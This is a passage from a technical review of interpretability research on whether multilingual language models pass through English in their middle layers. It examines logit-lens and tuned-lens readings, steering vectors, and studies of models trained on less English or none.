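They state the finding about function words only for those two models, and the averages suggest that it can't hold as strongly for the others. If half the words in a typical sentence are function words, 40% of them would have to pass through English for Gemma to average 70%, even if every content word did. Aya's average of 50% doesn't require any function words to pass through English. The distinction between function and content words is also less clear for pronouns, since the paper's examples of words that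 Llama selects in English include "they".

Where this pattern holds, it is evidence against the idea that the lens shows English mainly because it favours frequent tokens. If it had that bias, "the" would often rank first, and a matching rule that accepts a hit at any layer would count most French and Dutch articles as passing through English. The opposite happens in Aya and Llama. The matching partly explains the contrast, because some function words, such as *du* ("of the"), have no one-word English equivalent. But GPT-4o accepts "how" as a match for *waarop*, so it would probably accept "of" for *du*.

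*Language Defaults Before Content* found that English function words held almost half of the probability at one middle layer, which seems to conflict with Schut and colleagues' result. But its prompts started from English, and it summed the probability of all English function words, whether or not they matched the answer. Schut and colleagues tested whether the matching English word appears, such as "the" when the model is about to write *le*.

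Free text mainly adds this comparison between parts of speech, which the Llama-2 word lists could not provide because they consisted mostly of nouns. It also shows that English keeps returning as the model continues a French text that it has partly written itself, with no request to translate. But free text has no known answers, so the researchers could not measure how probable the English word was. "Water" counts equally whether the lens gives it 90% or 5%, as long as it ranks first at some layer. The rates therefore can't show how strongly a state favours English, or whether English came before the target language in each case.

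### Steering with English and other languages

A decoded token may have no influence on the output, so the team also intervened in the models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic or property. Schut gives the example of making a model continue the Dutch prompt *Ze had een* ("She had a") with *slecht* ("bad"), using English sentences to find the direction:

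1. Run ten English sentences containing "bad" and ten containing "good" through the model. Average each sentence's hidden states over its tokens at one layer, add up the averages in each group, and subtract the "good" total from the "bad" total. The result is the topic vector.
2. Subtract the states for ten English sentences from those for ten Dutch ones in the same way. This language vector pushes the output towards Dutch.
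3. Run the Dutch prompt and add each vector, multiplied by a weight, to the hidden states at its own layer.

The researchers then replace the English sentences in the first step with Dutch, French, German or Mandarin ones and compare the results. For words without a natural opposite, such as "thermodynamics", they use a general set of sentences for the subtraction. The original paper used weights of 5 for the topic and 10 for the language, which the team chose using five held-out words.

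The original scoring counted a sentence as a success if it contained the target word and did not become incoherent or repetitive. The thesis multiplies three scores, for topic, absence of repetition and fluency, so a sentence with a zero on any one scores zero overall. GPT-4o judges fluency, and the team checked 100 of its judgments per language by hand. Both versions report results for the best-performing layers.

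English steering vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors from the language of the prompt and output. The paper shows the size of this advantage in bar charts but doesn't give a number in the text. English vectors were also the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Schut and colleagues describe their result as consistent with *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, where steering in English worked about as well as steering in the target language, or slightly better.

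None of the listed criteria requires the output to be in the right language, so an English sentence could pass for a word such as "bus", which Dutch and English share. The team says it did not try to correct the models' tendency to slip into English. This could favour English vectors on some words, although the language vector works against it.

### Better vectors or English decisions?

Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts were truly shared, vectors from every language should work equally well. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a hidden state is the sum of a concept and a language:

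English vector = (bad + English) − (good + English) = bad − good

Dutch vector = (bad + Dutch) − (good + Dutch) = bad − good

If the languages share a space, the language cancels and both vectors should be the same. Unequal results would rule out a shared space only if ten sentences were enough to find the direction equally well in every language. A model trained on far more English may represent English sentences more consistently, in which case the English vector contains less error.

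Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared direction has a squared length of 1, and that each language's vector adds an error at right angles to it, with a squared length of 0.1 for English and 0.4 for Dutch. The English vector then has a cosine of 0.95 with the shared direction, and the Dutch vector has a cosine of 0.85. English sentences therefore give the better steering vector for Dutch text, although the shared direction is specific to neither language. If the two errors are also at right angles to each other, the cosine between the vectors is 0.81. Schut and colleagues measured a similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors from different languages.

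Adding the matching language vectors raised the similarity, so part of the difference between the topic vectors is specific to language and not random error. That doesn't show that the models make their decisions near English, and the steering result fits both accounts, which would be easier to distinguish if the vectors were computed from more sentences. If English leads because of random error, its lead should shrink as the errors average out, though the gap would remain if a model systematically represents Dutch badly.

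Schut concedes in the thesis that it is hard to tell whether a model thinks in English or merely encodes and decodes English better. She suggests looking at the content of concepts instead, and cites work on whether a model represents a pumpkin as orange, as in English-speaking countries, or green, as in Japan. An orange pumpkin would show whose texts the model learned from, but not that it uses English words, since a concept that isn't tied to any language could also include the colour orange.

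In a related experiment, *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that pushing the hidden states towards English improved results in small models but not in larger ones, so this is not a general fix for weak performance in other languages.

### Capital cities

The same study contains evidence that the models share concepts across languages. Schut and colleagues asked the models for capital cities in several languages and used causal tracing to find where the answer is stored. They added noise to the tokens for the country until the model no longer gave the answer, then restored hidden states from the noise-free run one at a time to see which brought it back. These states were in similar layers in all the languages.

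They then blended the hidden states for the same question in two languages, for instance "The capital of Canada is" in English and Dutch. If each state is the sum of a fact and a language, a blend with a share α of Dutch should be:

blend = Ottawa + α · Dutch + (1 − α) · English

The fact stays the same and only the language changes. The accuracy of the blends generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, as expected from this formula. Schut concludes that models represent such facts in a language-agnostic space, with language along a separate direction. This is close to the position of Wendler and colleagues, which the steering result was supposed to challenge. However, the test is easier than it sounds because many capitals, including Ottawa, have the same name in several of the languages.

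The blends also tended to produce answers in English, which the team interprets as a sign that the space centres on English. But a model biased towards English only at the output stage would show the same tendency.

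## Models trained on less English, or on none

If the English stage comes from the training data, a model trained on as much Japanese as English should show less of it, and a model trained without English should not show it at all. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the first prediction in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, using models built for Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic. For each language, they compared Llama-2 with two models, one made by further training an English-centred model and one trained on English and the other language together from the start.

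### Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp

The two Japanese models are Swallow, which is Llama-2 trained further on mostly Japanese text, and LLM-jp-3, which was trained from scratch. The table shows their training text and the languages the logit lens returns in the middle layers.

| Model | English | Japanese | Other | Japanese cloze | Chinese target | French target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
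| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% | English | English | English |
| Swallow (further training only) | 10% | 90% | 0% | both | both, English ahead | both, English ahead |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% | 48.6% | 7.4% | Japanese | Japanese ahead of English | English ahead of Japanese |

The published shares for LLM-jp-3 add up to 101.8%, so at least one of them must be wrong. The last two columns are based on *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, an earlier preprint by the same group (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). It describes these cases most clearly, but it covers an older version of LLM-jp. The 2025 results for LLM-jp-3 are consistent with the preprint's.

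Swallow's row is misleading about the model's overall training data. Its further training used 100 billion tokens, on top of Llama-2's two trillion, so its full training data was about 86% English and only 4% Japanese. The older LLM-jp was trained on 300 billion tokens, half in each language. It therefore had 150 billion tokens of Japanese to Swallow's 92 billion, but only a twelfth as much English, so the two models differ far more in the amount of English they were trained on than in the amount of Japanese.

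The test set has 166 words. Zhong and colleagues picked pairs from a database of Japanese and Chinese vocabulary that mean the same but are written differently, and had GPT-4 translate them into the other languages. The cloze and translation prompts follow the format that Wendler and colleagues used for Llama-2.

The scoring is different, because many of the answers take several tokens. For an answer with n tokens, the score at a given layer is:

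P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the probability the lens gives the first token. The researchers then feed the correct first token into the model, as if the model had written it, and read the probability of the second token at the same layer, and so on. Under this rule, the token "f" alone no longer counts as "flower".

The rule tends to give lower scores to words with more tokens. Llama-2 has no token for many Japanese characters and represents them as bytes, usually three for each character. If a layer gave every byte of a two-character word a probability of 80%, the word would score 0.8⁶, or 26%, while a one-token English word with the same probability would score 80%. Supplying the correct earlier tokens also reveals part of the answer. Once the model has read the first character of 音楽 ("music"), the second is easy to predict, so the later probabilities are weaker evidence about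 what the middle layers represented before the answer began.

On Japanese cloze sentences, Llama-2's middle layers decode to English, as Wendler and colleagues found for other languages. LLM-jp-3 decodes mostly to Japanese from the early layers on, with very little English, and Swallow decodes to both languages.

The models for the other languages largely repeat this pattern. Models with continued training in a new language show that language in their early layers, but most of them still favour English. Even Claire-Mistral, whose further training was entirely in French, gives French a low probability in its middle layers when it translates. The models trained on two languages from the start mainly decode to the non-English one. However, Lucie, a French model trained on about a third English and a third French, sometimes gives the English answer a higher probability. Zhong and colleagues attribute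 this to English words in the test set that also exist in French.

### Japanese on the way from French to Chinese

The translation task can use a target language that is neither English nor Japanese. When the models translate the French *préparation* into Chinese, the correct answer is 准备. Llama-2 shows the English fragment "prepar" in its middle layers, LLM-jp-3 shows the Japanese word 準備, and Swallow shows a mixture of the two.

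Within a single model, the intermediate language can depend on the target language. LLM-jp's intermediate layers favour Japanese when the target is Chinese and English when it is French. The source language also has an effect, mostly in earlier layers. In LLM-jp-3, the probability of a language close to the source tends to rise first, followed by that of a language close to the target, and finally that of the target itself. Zhong and colleagues call this pattern a "Probabilistic Cascade".

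A fixed preference for English tokens in the readout can't produce this switch, because the lens uses the same unembedding matrix for both targets, so the hidden states must differ. The model also doesn't always go through English words, since Japanese can be the most probable language in the intermediate layers before it reaches a Chinese answer.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that models activate whichever latent language is most similar to the source or target. But the similar languages in this experiment also share spelling. The Japanese and Chinese words for "music", 音楽 and 音乐, begin with the same character. If a vocabulary splits such words into characters, a state that favours the first character of the Chinese answer also raises the Japanese score. French and English have the same problem with *musique* and "music". Overlap is not the whole explanation, because Japanese 準備 and Chinese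 准备 have no character in common, but it could exaggerate the effect of similarity.

Swallow is an exception in the preprint. Japanese is more probable when it translates from Chinese to French than from French to Chinese. Zhong and colleagues wondered whether French–Chinese word pairs in the training text were responsible. Their later finding about source languages suggests a simpler reason, which is that Chinese as the source language could activate Japanese.

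### American answers to Japanese questions

A third task in the preprint concerns the content of the middle layers' predictions as well as their language. The prompt is a Japanese question about the month in which Japan's school year starts. The correct answer is April, but Llama-2's middle layers assign a higher probability to September, the usual month in the United States, and April overtakes it only in later layers. September appears once in Swallow, at layer 36, as the character 九 ("nine"), and does not appear as a competing answer in LLM-jp.

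In the Swallow reading, the answer is American but the token is not English. A concept learned mostly from English text could explain this, but a preference for English tokens would not. This is only one token at one layer, though, and "nine" might have come up for other reasons.

The 2025 paper has 49 questions for each language that say "our country" instead of naming the country. Asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 answers 英語, the Japanese word for English, while both Japanese models answer correctly. Across all the questions, Llama-2 gives the American answer a high probability in most middle layers, while the Japanese models favour the Japanese answer from earlier layers on. However, the American answer is written in English and the Japanese answer in Japanese, so this comparison can't separate the model's assumptions about the country from the language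 that the lens returns.

### When the dominant language is Chinese, or there is none

A stronger test is whether English text can pass through another language, and *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* reports a case where it does. The researchers ran the logit lens on 10,000 English and Chinese sentences from Wikipedia. They assigned a language to each reading based on how often each token occurs in web text in that language, so they did not need a known answer. Chinese text decoded to English in the middle layers of Llama models, while English text decoded to Chinese in Baichuan-2.

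The result fits the idea that a model's latent language follows its training data, but Baichuan-2's developers have not disclosed the mix of languages they trained it on. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* treats it as a mainly Chinese model, while Zhong and colleagues class it as balanced.

BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on a more even mix of languages, shows no clear language in its middle layers, where the top tokens are mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. To test whether BLOOM still represents meaning in a shared form, the researchers compared its hidden states for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations, using unrelated sentences as a baseline. Hidden states were more similar for translations than for unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers, as in the Llama models. Evidently, a model can share representations between two languages even when the logit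 lens does not decode them into words of either.

### Thirteen languages in Aya-23

Most of these experiments track only two or three languages, so they could miss others. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* tracks 13 in the 8B version of Aya-23. Each prompt contains five completed word translations and a sixth for the model to complete. At every layer, the researchers score the answer and its synonyms in all 13 languages, including those not in the prompt.

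They plot one task, English to Chinese, for three models:

| Model | Languages decoded in the middle and later layers |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1-8B | English until the final layers, then Chinese |
| Aya-23-8B | English strongest, with several others in layers 20–27, including Japanese |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Chinese across most layers, with some English and Japanese |

Japanese appears in Aya much as it does in LLM-jp on the way to Chinese, and the same caution applies because the researchers expect that some overlap between Japanese and Chinese tokens remains. English is the source language here, so part of its lead may come from the prompt. But the plots show that the source language need not dominate, since Chinese-LLaMA-2 decodes mostly to Chinese when given the same English word.

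Across 54 translation tasks, the researchers summarised each language's curve by the area under it. The text says Aya's areas differed significantly from Llama's for 8 of the 13 languages, but it lists only seven. The areas changed for 12 languages when the language was the output and for seven when it was the input. The study concludes that output languages influence the internal representations more than input languages do. That difference would be almost automatic if the areas include the final layers, where the model is about to produce the answer in the output language.

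The study's threshold of 0.1 also affects which languages appear in its plots. Suppose a layer gave English 30% and six other languages 9% each. Those six would total 54% together, but a plot that dropped every language below 10% would show only English. Yet even in a vocabulary as small as Llama-2's, a token with 9% is almost 3,000 times as likely as it would be if all tokens had equal probability.

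A model that concentrates on one language passes this cut-off easily, but one that divides its probability among many languages may seem to have no latent language. The Japanese in Aya is therefore more notable than its modest curve suggests, and the absence of other languages is weak evidence that they play no part. Plotting the same readings without the cut-off, next to a baseline of unrelated words, would show how much the cut-off removes.

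### Shared features without English

Comparisons of existing models leave many differences uncontrolled, so *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* trains new ones. The four main models are in the style of GPT-2, each with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. English makes up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their training text, and German, French, Arabic and Chinese share the rest equally. A fifth model is trained without English, with 25% of its text in each of the other four languages.

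The team's cross-layer transcoders replace the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every token separately. Only a few of the transcoders' features are active at a time. Each feature takes the hidden state at one layer as input and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones, so researchers can trace which features led to a prediction.

To find out whether languages share features, the team counted how often each feature was active in text from each language. If p(l) is the share of a feature's active sequences that are in language l, its multilingual score is:

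H = −Σ p(l) · log p(l)

The team rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature active only in French text scores 0, one equally active in two of the five languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score starts low, rises in the middle layers and falls again towards the output. The curve has much the same shape for every share of English. It also appears in the model trained without English, where it peaks in layers 5 and 6. The paper compares this curve with that of an "English-dominant" model, but according to the caption, that model had only 20% English. Smaller, four-layer models have no such rise, so the phases may separate only in deeper models.

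The model trained without English is the most informative because the multilingual score does not distinguish shared concepts from an English pivot. If a model translated every language into English words, its feature for the word "flower" would be active for *fleur*, *Blume* and "花" alike, and would get the maximum score. A model that has never seen English can't translate into it, yet the same shared structure forms there. Models therefore don't need English to build this structure, and calling it an English space confuses the structure with the words that lie near it in some models.

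The score measures how widely languages share a feature, not which words the hidden state would decode to, so this result does not show that the shared space is language-neutral in a model whose training data is 90% English. The paper reports no logit lens curves for the model trained without English. That model's middle layers might decode to French or to nothing readable, as in BLOOM.

Other results from the same models suggest that English does have a special status when it dominates the training data. The dominant language has fewer features that are active across most of its text, which the team interprets as a sign that English is the default output and needs less explicit marking. If so, the model would lean towards English near the output even if languages shared the middle layers evenly. The team also reports that the overlap between features specific to English and those specific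 to other languages grows from 77% to 84% as the share of English rises. Overlaps this large are hard to reconcile with the team's definition, which requires at least half of a feature's active sequences to be in one language. Under that definition, a feature could be specific to two languages only if its active sequences were split exactly in half between them.

Sharing also has limits. The circuits for prepositions and determiners stay largely specific to one language, which matches what Schut and colleagues found for function words. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (Arnett, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests for shared grammar through structural priming, in which reading a construction in one language makes the matching construction more likely in another. In small models trained on controlled amounts of each language, the effect depended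 on which language came first and was less robust between less similar languages.

### Vocabulary, size and continued training

The models differ in more than their training data, so the data mix may not fully explain the lens results. Swallow, for example, has a vocabulary of 43,176 tokens, compared with Llama-2's 32,000. According to the preprint, Swallow's vocabulary contains whole Japanese words that Llama-2 splits into smaller tokens, so some of the new Japanese readings could come from the vocabulary rather than from a change in how the model processes text.

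The older LLM-jp has a vocabulary of 96,867 tokens, so the same doubt applies to its comparison with Llama-2, but less to the difference between the two Japanese models. Both can display Japanese, yet on Japanese cloze sentences English remains strong in Swallow and nearly vanishes from LLM-jp. This difference more likely comes from how much English each model was trained on, or from whether English came first. Model size can't explain it, because both models have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers.

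Swallow and LLM-jp differ in both training order and language mix, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Swallow was trained on English first and Japanese afterwards, while LLM-jp was trained on both together. Separating the effects would require training a model on Swallow's mix of 86% English and 4% Japanese in random order and comparing it with Swallow.

There is better evidence that continued training itself makes a difference. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) compared Qwen-3-8B with a version that had received further training on Japanese, applying the logit lens to the first token of each model's written reasoning. The original Qwen moved towards English in earlier layers. The test could not measure how much of the remaining text was Japanese, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters. The further-trained model had also gone through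 other stages of training.

The same study rewarded both models for reasoning in Japanese. After a few hundred steps, the version with Japanese training reasoned in Japanese in every case, while the original Qwen still did so in only 6 of 192 samples after 15,000 steps. Whatever the lens shows, the further training evidently changed the model in a way that the reward alone could not. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, is unlikely to explain Aya's results, since Bayazit and colleagues found that it causes little systematic shift towards English.

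The self-trained models in the transcoder study avoid most of these problems. They share one vocabulary of 119,547 tokens, built from equal amounts of text in all five languages. Arabic words still split into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English words, and the first few layers have to reassemble the Arabic fragments. The model trained on 20% of each language also performs best in English. An advantage for English therefore need not come from its share of the training data.

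But these models are tiny by current standards, and a shared vocabulary doesn't guarantee that models trained on different languages develop the same shared space. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 matched 310-million-parameter models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They measured where 1,000 English concepts fell along 50 contrasts in meaning, such as red versus white. Adding a language moved the English concepts more than changing the random seed did, and this held across 32 comparisons that controlled for the amount of English and of training overall. Other languages therefore influence how models represent English, as well as the reverse. Running the logit lens on non-English prompts in a similar set of models that differ only in their share of English would test the role of the data mix more directly than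 any comparison of Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp.

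## The tuned lens and the objection that it hides the English stage

Even if the models being compared were perfectly matched, the logit lens results would be open to doubt, because the lens gives inaccurate readings for some models in any language. Belrose and colleagues documented these faults and designed the tuned lens to correct them. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, which is not English when the prompt is French or Chinese. It could therefore remove an English stage from the readings whether that stage is real or an artifact of the logit lens.

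### Faults of the logit lens

The logit lens barely works on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from EleutherAI. Nostalgebraist noticed this in 2021 and tried passing each hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it, which only partly helped. Even with this extension, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B when the input was part of the abstract of the paper that introduced the transformer.

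In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, the logit lens often returns the input token instead of a plausible continuation. BLOOM is also the multilingual model for which *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* found no clear language in the middle layers. That finding may be due more to the lens than to BLOOM, although Belrose and colleagues tested only a small version of the model, with 560 million parameters.

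A lens that repeats the input tokens could also seem to reveal a latent language. When a model continues a French text, such a lens would show French whatever the model is computing. But repetition could not have produced the English in Llama-2, because the last input token in Wendler and colleagues' prompts is a quotation mark.

Another fault is bias. Belrose and colleagues call a lens biased if, averaged over a large body of text, it gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does and others less. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

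KL(p ‖ q) = sum of p(v) · log₂[p(v) / q(v)] over all tokens v

Here p(v) is a token's average probability at the final layer and q(v) is its average probability under the lens. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it is around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens's average probabilities for the tokens the model favours are typically too low by a factor of 16 to 32. For comparison, the divergence between the average predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which is about 75 times larger, is 0.0068 bits.

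If this bias favoured English tokens, the logit lens would show an English stage in a model that had none. The size of the bias doesn't reveal which tokens it favours, but *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence. In the early layers of Pythia-6.9B, the logit lens strongly underestimates the most frequent tokens, and most of its top tokens are outside the thousand most frequent. This counts against the idea that the lens favours English because it favours common tokens, at least in early layers. The test used only English Wikipedia text, so it can't show which languages the bias would favour.

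A real English stage would also count as bias by Belrose and colleagues' measure. If a model passed through English whenever it wrote Chinese, its middle layers would systematically give English more probability than the final layer does. Correcting that bias on Chinese text would then remove the real English stage along with any artefact.

The remaining fault is drift, a change in what a hidden state's coordinates mean from layer to layer. *Tuned Lens*, FAR and EleutherAI's documentation for the software that trains these lenses, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched between layers. Belrose and colleagues tracked this in Pythia 12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. Two coordinates with extreme variance appear at layer 4 and dominate the comparison from then on. Without them,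 the matrices grow steadily less alike as the distance between layers increases. The unembedding matrix fits the final layer, which often differs sharply from the ones before it.

Drift alone could make the logit lens return English words. Suppose the middle layers encode language along one direction and the last layer along another. The logit lens might then decode the meaning but not the language, and return the word nearest to the concept alone. In Llama-2 that would usually be an English word, even if the hidden state already encoded a Chinese one.

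*The Latin Substrate* avoids poorly calibrated readings from early layers by using only the last ten layers. This doesn't help with studying the English stage in the largest Llama-2, which ends before those layers.

### Building the tuned lens

The logit lens treats everything that the later layers add as zero. But if those layers usually add something similar, zero is an arbitrary choice, and the final normalisation receives a vector unlike any it met in training. Belrose and colleagues therefore begin by replacing the zero with a constant vector bₗ, which they learn separately for each layer:

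lens with a bias = U · Norm(hₗ + bₗ)

A constant can make up for a shift between layers, but not for a rotation or a stretch. For this they add a matrix Aₗ, which can mix and rescale the coordinates:

tuned lens = U · Norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

Together, Aₗ and bₗ form the translator for layer l. The tuned lens still uses the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix U, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout.

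To find good values, the researchers run the model on a large body of text. At every position they compare the lens's distribution with the model's final distribution and adjust the translator to reduce the average of

KL(final distribution ‖ lens distribution)

The translator is trained to match the model's own prediction, including its mistakes, rather than the actual next word in the text. If it were trained on the actual next word, it might learn facts about the text that the model hasn't learned, and researchers would wrongly attribute those facts to the model.

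Each translator starts with an identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a bias of zero, so the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens before training. Training runs for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. It uses gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate that starts at 1 and falls linearly. Training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

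For a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as the smallest Llama-2, each translator has a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a bias, which together contain about 16.8 million parameters. Translators for 32 layers have 537 million parameters, around 8% of the model's size. Learning a new unembedding matrix for every layer would require even more, at 131 million parameters per layer. Belrose and colleagues found that this alternative needed more training and often predicted worse.

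### Does it describe the model?

The main test of the tuned lens is perplexity, which measures how uncertain predictions are about the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, the tuned lens has a lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and it also works on GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Its bias is also much smaller than the logit lens's.

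A translator trained for one layer usually also works on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for conversation. On general text, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On conversations, they found no significant difference. Vicuna is a light modification of its base model, though, and translators trained on a base model could work much less well on a model such as Swallow, whose further training was mostly in Japanese.

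Low perplexity does not show that a reading describes the layer it comes from. A lens that reproduced the model's final output from every layer would have the same perplexity as the model, but it would show no intermediate stages.

To find out whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues ran two causal tests. In one, they searched for the directions in a hidden state whose removal changes the lens's output most. They then erased each direction from the model's own hidden states, replacing the component along it with its average value, and measured how much the model's final output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that strongly influenced the lens but not the model.

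The other test measured whether the lens's output and the model's final output changed in the same way. The team took a state and replaced its values along the ten most important directions with values from a different text. If this moved the lens's output towards "dog", for example, the model's final output should also have moved towards "dog". In Pythia 160M, the agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at all layers, and it grew with depth.

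These tests are good evidence that a tuned lens decodes information the model later uses, but they don't show whether the model has already used it at the layer being decoded.

### How training can remove the English

Wendler and colleagues base their objection on that gap. A tuned lens learns to map intermediate states to the final, non-English prediction even if those states correspond to English, so its training would "optimize away" the English signal they were looking for. *RomanLens* (2025), which looks for words spelled in Latin letters inside models writing in other scripts, avoids the tuned lens for the same reason.

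The invented model with three coordinates shows how this happens. Its middle state, (2, 0, 1), encodes a language-neutral concept and a signal to answer in Chinese. The logit lens decodes this state as "flower" and the final state, (2, 2, 1), as "花". The KL divergence between the two outputs is 2.9 bits, and the tuned lens is trained to reduce it.

It can do so with a single change. A translator that adds twice the third coordinate to the second turns (2, 0, 1) into (2, 2, 1), so "花" replaces "flower" and the divergence falls to zero. The model has not changed, and its middle state still has no language.

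The same thing happens if the middle state is English. At (2, −1, 1), the divergence is 7.0 bits, so training has even more to gain from removing the English. Adding three times the third coordinate is enough:

| Middle state | Logit lens | Translator adds to the language coordinate | Tuned lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0, 1), concept without a language | 88% flower | 2 × note | 98% 花 |
| (2, −1, 1), English word | 99% flower | 3 × note | 98% 花 |
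| (2, 2, 1), Chinese word | 98% 花 | nothing | 98% 花 |

The tuned lens gives the same reading whether the model passes through English words, through shared concepts or through neither, so a reading without English doesn't rule out any of the three.

The translator would also pass the causal tests. Suppose the later layers of the toy model do exactly what the first translator does, adding twice the note to the language coordinate. Erasing the note then leaves (2, 0, 0), and both the tuned lens and the final output change from "花" to "flower". The logit lens does worse on this test because it gives 88% "flower" with or without the note. A lens can therefore agree better with the model because it performs the later layers' computation early.

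The trick works because a single direction separates the Chinese words from the English ones in the toy vocabulary. If every Chinese word differed from its English counterpart in its own way, adding one direction would not turn one language into the other. Real models probably share this property to some degree, since Schut and colleagues could push a model's output towards Dutch by adding a single language vector. A real translator can also use many more directions.

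Drift complicates the objection, because the same translator could be correcting a mistake. We could say that the middle layers keep language in the third coordinate and the last layer keeps it in the second. Then (2, 0, 1) was a Chinese word all along, and the logit lens decoded it as "flower" because it read the language from the wrong coordinate. In the toy model, this is only a different description of the same numbers. In a real model, the two descriptions differ in substance if the later layers still have to select a word, for instance from two Chinese synonyms, because a state that contains a concept and an instruction leaves that choice open and a finished word does not.

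### Does the tuned lens run ahead in practice?

Results on real models suggest that the tuned lens makes answers decodable in earlier layers than the logit lens does. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trained tuned lenses on 100 million tokens of web text. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, its measure of how well the answers to geography questions could be decoded rose from 0.26 with the logit lens to 0.70 with the tuned lens.

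The study used both lenses to choose the layer at which a steering vector would work best. The logit lens led to the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five families of tasks, and the tuned lens did so for one. For analogies, the tuned lens led to layer 21 instead of layer 24, and steering at layer 21 had 8% of the best possible effect. The answer could be predicted at layer 21, but it was not yet in a form that steering could influence.

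*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of models, similarly warns that the tuned lens may obscure intermediate steps. It cites work by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in which the tuned lens skipped more of the intermediate computation than the logit lens did.

But a tuned lens does not always reproduce the model's final output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave Gemma 4 E4B sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-symbol probabilities can be calculated. The paper trained a tuned lens only to match the model's output, not the true probabilities. Even so, the lens's readings from early and middle layers were closer to the true probabilities than the final output was. The later layers evidently made the prediction worse, and the lens still showed the earlier, better one.

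Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues (2023) in which the examples in a prompt have wrong labels. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, readings from an early layer were more accurate than the final answers, which fell to chance. A tuned lens can therefore detect when a model's middle layers hold a different answer from the one it gives.

The English stage could be harder to preserve. Deliberately wrong labels are rare in ordinary training text, so the translators had little opportunity to learn to turn the right answer into the wrong one. But if a model passes through English whenever it writes Chinese, a lens trained on Chinese text has an opportunity to learn the step from English to Chinese at almost every word. How much a tuned lens hides therefore depends on its training text.

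### A lens fitted to English can add English

If the lens is fitted to English text, the translator doesn't learn to turn English into another language, because the model's final predictions are also in English. This addresses the objection, but the translator may instead learn to add English that isn't in the hidden state.

In the toy model, let the note be 0 when the answer is in English. The middle state for "flower" is then (2, 0, 0), and the final state is (2, −1, 0). A translator fitted to such text learns to subtract 1 from the language coordinate, but it learns nothing about the note because the note never varies. When we apply this lens to the Chinese run, it turns (2, 0, 1) into (2, −1, 1) and raises "flower" from 88% to 99%, so a state without a language looks like an English word.

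The effect is clearest when a state contains no information about the answer, because the best a translator can do then is return the average prediction over its fitting text. For an early layer of the toy model, a translator fitted on English text in which flowers and tables are equally common gives "flower" and "table" about 50% each and "花" less than 1%. The logit lens gives all three the same probability. Early English from a lens fitted this way therefore doesn't indicate an English stage.

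Gupta and colleagues observed this kind of average in real models. They used published tuned lenses to read four models, including Llama-2-7B, on passages from English Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most frequent in the collection, compared with about a third at the final layer. They conclude that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them as context accumulates.

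They also tested whether the training loss was responsible by training new translators in which the word "the" counted only a thousandth as much as usual in the loss. It was still the second most common top token in the early layers. They take this as evidence that the frequent tokens come from the model and not from the lens. The test is too narrow to answer the question of language, because it reduces the weight of one English word and leaves the rest of the English fitting text unchanged. A more direct check would be to fit the lens to text in another language and see whether "the" still appears.

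He, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on later layers in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They fitted pairs of lenses, one to English web text and one to Chinese, and applied both to the same hidden states. Some pairs were ridge translators, relatives of the tuned lens that use penalised linear regression, and others were Jacobian lenses, a newer type built from derivatives. When Qwen3.5-9B was given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, a Jacobian lens fitted to English returned "London" from layer 26, and one fitted to Chinese returned "伦敦", the Chinese name for London.

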